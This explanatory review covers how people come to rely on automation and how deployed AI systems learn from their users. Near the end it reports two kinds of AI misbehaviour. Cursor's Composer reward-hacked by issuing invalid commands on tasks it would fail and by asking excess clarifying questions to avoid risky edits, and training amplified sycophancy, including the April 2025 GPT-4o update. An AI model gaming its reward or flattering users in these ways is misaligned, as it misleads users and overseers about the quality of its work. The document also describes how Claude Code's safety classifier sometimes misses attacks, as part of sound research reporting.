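Partly automated cars steer and keep their distance on motorways, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over, so the car monitors the driver. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes two month-long studies of how people respond to this monitoring. The IIHS, an American research body that car insurers fund, conducted them with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

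In the first study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo S90. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than when they drove unassisted. The researchers divided them into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, as the account of gradual withdrawal predicts. The third did not, but its members were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. Some drivers evidently stopped paying attention before the automation had gone long without a failure.

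The second study followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 and had never used partial automation before. The car's Autopilot system monitored attention by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it displayed a reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. Over just more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

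Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while warnings that escalated fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated. Around the reminders, they looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before, so escalated warnings alone were a misleading measure of attention. People learned to exploit a machine that always followed the same rule, as they had in the earlier game experiment in which a program copied every move.

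About half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. In those cases, a quick nudge was a reasonable response. IIHS also acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure, since frequent short lapses may be less dangerous than a few long ones. With only 14 drivers, individuals also strongly affected the results, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

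### Adopting a chatbot's answer

Drivers and plant operators watch a process, while someone who asks a chatbot a question receives a finished answer, often with an explanation, and has to decide whether to work the problem out as well. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting such an answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result.

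Their three experiments used seven puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short justification.

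People with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, against 65 per cent for people without access, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. About half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. The table gives the percentage of puzzles people solved in the two experiments. The chatbot columns include puzzles where people had access to the chatbot but did not open it.

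| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

People given monetary rewards and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people given neither. But they also did much better unaided, and wrong advice still left them about 19 points below their unaided level, compared with about 12 points for the other group. The treatment made people better at the puzzles without making the chatbot's errors less damaging. The difference between 12 and 19 deserves little weight, because the unaided figures come from a single puzzle per person. Everyone in the treated group received both rewards and feedback, so it is also unclear which of the two helped.

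In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Under this limit, frequent users of the chatbot solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

"Surrender" is a strong word for some of this behaviour. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves, so a participant who worked on a puzzle, made the usual mistake and found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent in the first experiment is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 79.8 per cent who followed wrong advice. Following the chatbot was also not clearly foolish. If it was right half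 the time, accuracy with the chatbot in that experiment averages about 51 per cent, which is better than people did alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice.

These results revise the older account, because many participants accepted the chatbot's errors within a few minutes, without first seeing a long run of good answers from it. They may have carried over trust from using similar programs. As in the flight simulations, people scrutinised the system more when its failures were noticeable. Without feedback, a chatbot's failures are hard to notice because a fluent wrong answer looks just like a right one.

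### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents provide field data on a much larger scale. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. When Anthropic first collected these data, the agent asked for permission before each action unless users turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was above 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions.

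Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something needs correcting, which suggests active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes instead that users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. The same figures support both descriptions. Even experienced users leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

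Interruptions probably rise partly because a user who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, whereas a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample classified by Anthropic's own model, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user already had enough help. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, so the figures do not show that experience changed anyone.

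To tell complacency from good supervision, researchers need to know how many errors the agent makes and what share of them people catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides part of this information for permission prompts. Users approve 97 per cent of them, but most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

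The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits the older account of withdrawn attention, but most of the failure was present from the start, when about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful on real projects. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the comparison between early and late prompts could mislead unless Anthropic placed the dangerous commands at random.

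Real users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. When they review a plan, they judge whether it fits what they want, which they know better than the agent does, and they are asked to do this less often than to approve a command. Their high approval rate for commands is therefore hard to explain as a general loss of interest in supervising.

If approval prompts catch so little, experienced users lose less protection than it seems by turning them off. Watching the agent and interrupting it may well be better supervision when mistakes are slow, visible and easy to undo, such as a misguided redesign of a program, but it is poor protection against a command that deletes a database in a second. Nobody has yet tested experienced users who approve automatically by planting such errors in their sessions and counting how many they stop, so it remains a plausible guess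 that they monitor effectively.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a separate program reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The program blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, including all but six of those the testers had refused. Requiring approval from both the program and the person would therefore have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the program alone. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and it chose commands that were clearly dangerous. Even after Anthropic strengthened the program, it missed 7 per cent of test attacks designed by the safety firm Apollo Research.

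This is the automatic alarm that Bainbridge considered necessary, and it raises her question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the program blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and by then the user may not have looked at a command for hours.

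## Skill: what people can still do when the automation is removed

Someone who notices a failure in time still has to be able to do the job without the machine. Deskilling is a loss of ability caused by using a tool and measured without it. It is easy to confuse with never having learned a skill, or with choosing not to use one. For example, if a taxi driver, a student and a courier all follow their phones across the same city, only the taxi driver may be deskilled. He knew the streets twenty years ago but has forgotten them since he began following the phone. The student moved there last year and never learned them, while the courier knows every street and uses the phone for its traffic reports.

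A courier, a driver and a student all navigate by phone. The courier can still find her way without it, the driver has lost that skill, and the student never learned it. A test without phones can tell the courier's unused skill from the missing skill of the other two, but telling the driver from the student requires a record of what each could do earlier. They need different training, because the driver may need only a few weeks' practice, while the student has to start from the beginning.

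Researchers also need a comparison group, because skills can change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Suppose people who use a tool for a year drop from 80 to 70 on an unaided test, while similar people without the tool drop from 80 to 76. The tool then accounts for six of the ten points. The study also has to last long enough for people to forget, which takes more than an afternoon for a well-learned skill. If performance falls after ten minutes with a chatbot, the cause is probably something other than forgetting.

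### Pilots who can fly but lose their place

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the plane along it.

The 16 pilots still flew well by hand. They flew part of the test without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer. Only two said they ever practised like this, but on arrival the group strayed from an assigned course once in 48 attempts and from an assigned altitude five times. With full automation the figures were zero and one, and the differences were not statistically significant. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed the assigned speed 12 times in 32 if they steered by hand while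 the automation managed the engines, but only twice in 32 if they controlled both themselves. Mixing manual and automatic control seems to have caused more trouble than flying entirely by hand.

The pilots did much worse at navigation, which they had to do by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, but seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots remembered how to work the equipment but failed to keep track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

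The researchers also switched off the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots, then introduced faults in the instruments. Almost every pilot said something was wrong. But when one altimeter gave false readings, five did not compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, half of them at least four times.

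Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores for comparison, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Forgetting is the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, because all 16 pilots reported thorough training with radio beacons and none had practised recently. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which trained pilots stopped flying altogether for four months. Those pilots kept their control skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. Automation may therefore weaken skills mainly by giving pilots fewer chances to practise.

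Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they let their minds drift. But mind-wandering could also have caused the errors that day without any lasting loss of skill.

### Fewer growths found in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Because the program ran on only some days, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025)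 could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before the AI program was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience, so they had certainly learned the skill.

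All four clinics introduced the program at about the same time, so none could serve as a comparison. Anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter could have contributed to the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. But adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many growths they find. If the doctors were busier and worked faster that winter, that alone could have lowered their detection rate.

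Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change of habit seems more likely. Zhou describes an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they used a detection program. A doctor who gets used to looking around less may continue to do so when the program is off, even if she could search as well as ever once someone pointed it out. She would not be deskilled in the strict sense, but her patients would be no better off than if she were.

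Other evidence on colonoscopy is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" for examinations with computer-aided detection. Randomized trials would show more clearly than another before-and-after comparison whether doctors lose skill. They could assign doctors or clinics to work with or without the program for a year or more, then test all of them without it.

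### Practice with a chatbot, an exam without one

The best-known experiment on learning took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. Their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

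In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three practice conditions. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a guided tutor that used the same model. Its hidden instructions included the correct solution, common student mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

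| Condition | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

The figures for the two chatbots are their estimated effects added to the textbook group's average. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the guided tutor raised them by 127 per cent. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, or about five points out of 100. The guided group's exam scores did not differ significantly from the textbook group's.

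When the researchers repeatedly asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But its reasoning errors on a practice problem did not noticeably worsen students' results on the matching exam question. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main problem was that students relied on the chatbot and did less of the work themselves. Students who had used it did not believe they had learned less.

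This was a failure to learn, so it is weak evidence about deskilling. The exam came straight after the practice, and the textbook group's average of 32 suggests that most students had not yet mastered the material. The trial also cannot show that hints alone made the guided tutor safer, because that tutor had the correct solutions as well. Both chatbots would have looked very successful on practice work alone, but students who used the guided tutor did no better on the exam than students with textbooks, even though it had more than doubled practice scores.

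### Programmers who did not write the code

Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

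In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the comparison group used AI despite explicit warnings not to. For the main experiment, the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than people working alone. That is about 15 per cent of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin give 17 per cent, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without it. The assistant did not make people significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People working alone had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably explains why they did better. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no obvious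 interest in producing this finding.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four participants had it write everything and pasted in the results. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Two others had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the code, and scored 86 per cent. Seven asked only about concepts, fixed their own errors and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may simply have asked better questions.

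The assistant in that experiment was a chatbot, not a coding agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group had an agent that edited their code. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

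Students who used the agent finished faster and produced more accurate pages, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Both groups then had to add features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete pages. After adjustment for how well the first version worked, they did worse. In both groups, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better. In the agent group, however, their first pages were no more accurate than other students', so a teacher or employer could not have told from those pages alone who understood the code.

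This experiment measured students' understanding of one program, which is different from general programming skill. A student could forget how her page works and still be able to write another. But anyone who supervises an agent needs to understand the specific code it is working on. Most of the students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less.

### Giving up on fractions

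Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used problems that most adults learned to solve at school. In their first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had been given the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

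Part of this gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the chatbot could help weak participants reach three. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they screened participants on three easy problems before introducing the chatbot. The solve rates were 71 and 77 per cent, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse after losing the chatbot.

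In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as those who never had the chatbot. Because people chose what to ask, the gap may partly reflect how willing they were to make an effort. The groups had done equally well on three easy problems beforehand, but those may not have been enough to reveal such a difference.

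A quarter of an hour is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. The people without the chatbot had just solved a series of similar problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they were in better practice. Liu and colleagues also think that a chatbot leads people to expect immediate answers and so to give up sooner. Participants lost no money by skipping a problem, so some may have been able to solve the problems but seen no reason to. Repeating the test with payment for correct answers would help to show how many could still solve them.

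### Gains that outlast the tool

Losing access to AI can also return people to roughly where they started. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI but not after it was removed. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants gained no lasting skills from using it, but they did not lose any either.

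AI-written hints can help people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to practise algebra or statistics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no help, but the ChatGPT and tutor groups did not differ significantly from each other.

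Customer-support agents also stayed faster when they lost access to an AI tool. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a program that suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. Agents with the program resolved 15 per cent more problems on average, and the less experienced ones gained most. When an outage made the program unavailable, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before its introduction, and those who had used it longer showed larger gains. Experience on the job may explain part of this, but the company introduced the program gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with colleagues who did not yet have it.

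Professional Go players also improved, although programs now play far better than they do. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. The quality of players' decisions rose markedly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and they played more moves that nobody had tried before. The study had no comparison group, since every professional could study the new programs. Its scoring may also favour players who have memorised moves the program rates highly. Still, players must find their moves in tournaments without a program's help, so the study measures unaided performance over several years.

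Amateurs have learned from AI how to beat it at Go. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei, 2025) describes how researchers at the safety organisation FAR AI used one program to find a weakness in Go programs that outperform people. The researchers then taught amateurs to exploit the weakness, and the amateurs won.

### Why the results differ

The support agents and the two programmers who questioned the assistant's code suggest that complete answers, not just hints, can teach people who still have to do something with them. The agents' program wrote complete replies, but an agent had to decide whether each reply suited the customer, and she soon saw whether it worked. She also met similar problems many times a day. A student who copies a solution into a practice sheet gets none of this. A tool's designer can encourage users to work with its answers, but cannot guarantee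 that they will.

Beginners can learn the most from a good example, which helps explain why new support agents gained so much, but they also miss the most learning if the tool does the work for them. The relevant experience is with the particular task. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, even programmers with more than seven years' experience scored lower on average with the assistant, because the library was new to them too. Experts working on familiar tasks have already learned the skills, so the danger for them is that they stop practising.

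The Go players study with programs but never stopped playing without them, which their living depends on. The pilots occasionally flew by hand but never navigated by beacon, and their errors matched this difference in practice fairly closely, although hand-eye skills also fade more slowly. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers, gives a first indication of which of their skills might be at risk. Respondents reported that with AI they less often read documentation, stepped through code to see what it was doing, or talked problems over with colleagues. They reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems independently, about as often as before. These are their own impressions, and someone who fixes a bug by asking an assistant may count it as practice even though she learns very little from it.

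Regular practice without the tool can help, but it has to cover the right skill. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training handled the simulated failures no better than the others. They suspect that such training covers only a few familiar faults and so leaves pilots unprepared for others. They recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, in flight or on computer simulators. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation's work more actively, but doubt how well people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

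## Learning from use: how machines change through their users

People who rely on a machine may practise less, but their work with it leaves records that its developer can use to improve it. Learning from use is any change in a deployed system that comes from records of how people use it. A translation program that improves because its developer bought more dictionaries has not learned from use, although its users may not be able to tell the difference.

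Learning from use takes four main forms, which differ in what changes, how soon, and for whom.

| Form of learning | What changes | How soon | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Notes added to the text the model processes | By the next conversation | One user |
| Adaptation for one user | What the software offers first, or a small set of extra parameters | From the next use to the next day | One user |
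| Retraining on pooled ratings | The model's parameters | Weeks or months | Everyone who uses the model |
| Reinforcement learning on what users accept, edit or reject | The model's parameters | Hours at the fastest | Everyone who uses the model |

### Changes for one user

A stored note changes only the model's input. If the note records that a user is allergic to nuts, the model can give her a cake recipe without them, but it hasn't become better at writing recipes.

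The notes a chatbot keeps about a user can still change it as they accumulate. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that by her 500th exchange with a chatbot that remembers, a user is dealing with a meaningfully different chatbot from the one she had at her tenth, partly because of her own behaviour. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the size of the difference.

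Software can also adapt to one user by changing what it offers her. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that suggests reusable fragments from a person's earlier requests to a language model. It records whether she accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one. If she keeps rewriting the same preference, the system saves her version and puts it first in similar situations. It lowers the rank of fragments she has often rejected. Here too, the language model stays the same.

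Other systems adjust their parameters for one person, as the paralysed man's speech decoder did when it was recalibrated. Retraining a whole language model for every user would be expensive, so a developer can leave the model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's output. The adapter can learn from one user's reactions overnight without affecting anyone else.

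### From ratings to rewards

Retraining on pooled ratings usually starts with a reward model, a second program that scores any answer. The developer trains it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ, then

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))

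This is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent.

Suppose a user asks for comments on an essay that contains a factual error. One answer corrects the error, and the other praises the essay and ignores the error. If 55 per cent of raters choose the praise, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The raters' slight preference for flattery thus becomes a small, consistent bonus in the reward model's scores.

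The next stage of training can make this bonus matter much more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of that stage. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is wrong. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the essay example, this multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2β). If the model flattered in 20 per cent of such cases before this training, the results are as follows.

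| Strength of training, β | Share of flattering answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 23 |
| 5 | 41 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 20 | 93 |

A model can therefore end up flattering nearly always even if only a slight majority of raters preferred flattery. By the same calculation, if 55 per cent of them had preferred the correction, the model would almost never flatter.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers made the kept answer more likely to agree with the user. On the other questions, it made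 agreement less likely. Because the errors were added deliberately, the 30 to 40 per cent figure doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

One possible reason is that raters share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias will be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They did not test this, but users who click a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions.

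### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure with sycophancy followed an update to its GPT-4o model that added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

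OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who rates an answer immediately may like advice that she later regrets following.

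The update had done well in tests before release. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped to train the model. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings without giving better advice would do well in both training and the A/B test.

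OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Flattery may also bring users back. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers increased users' trust, preference and dependence and made them less willing to take responsibility or repair conflicts. A developer that rewards a model for frequent use could therefore reinforce flattery without asking whether people liked an answer.

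Meta openly aims to increase use of its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions that the company developed between January 2024 and September 2025 using internal tests and real conversations. Seven of the eight versions released publicly increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Meta took its main reward from trained annotators because it found users' behaviour too noisy. It also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. The characters' success rate at following instructions also rose, from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent, so a system can become more engaging and more capable at the same time.

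### Training on what programmers accept

Cursor, a code editor, trains its models on how programmers respond to the models' output. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Reinforcement learning gives each action a number, the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

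0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore maximises its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the user is more than 25 per cent likely to accept it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

Each adjustment must be calculated from reactions to suggestions made by the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version and collect reactions to it before making the next adjustment. In September 2025 this took between one and a half and two hours.

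The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers' acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions per opportunity hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. The model therefore interrupts programmers much less, but this doesn't show that it writes better code.

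Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from people's work with the current version, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters, and tests the result for serious faults before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer messages expressing dissatisfaction, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and they are given without margins of error.

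During training, Composer sometimes learned to raise its reward without improving its work, a problem known as reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to another program. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Without a correction, the number of edits would have fallen steeply.

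Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done are more likely to reject poor results that a benchmark would accept. This is plausible when a program fails to finish the job, but less convincing for faults that users cannot see or even enjoy, as the GPT-4o update showed. Cursor itself discovered the excess questions by monitoring how often the model made edits.

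### Pleasing a user and learning her skills

A system has learned to please a user if its output wins her approval more often, and it has learned her skill if it can perform the task to her standard without her, whether or not it can surpass her. Systems often learn both, since good work tends to win approval, but approval may not reflect skill when the user cannot judge the work or doesn't check it.

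What a system can learn from its users depends on the type of record they leave. Suppose a tax adviser uses an AI assistant to draft letters, and one draft omits an allowance that her client can claim. If she rejects the draft, the system learns only that something was wrong. If she adds the missing paragraph, the record contains some of her expertise, which training can use. If she approved a letter with a hidden mistake, her approval would teach the system to repeat it.

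A user's complaint can supply more detail than a rejection. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, then has to repeat that she wanted only yes or no. The proposed method computes the probability of each word in the original answer with and without her complaint in the model's input. The training signal is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the answer began with "Well", and the complaint lowers the probability of that word from 0.4 to 0.01, the signal is ln(0.01/0.4), or about −3.7, and training makes "Well" less likely in such answers. The method depends on the complaint being right, so a user who wrongly insists that seven times eight is 54 could supply a harmful signal.

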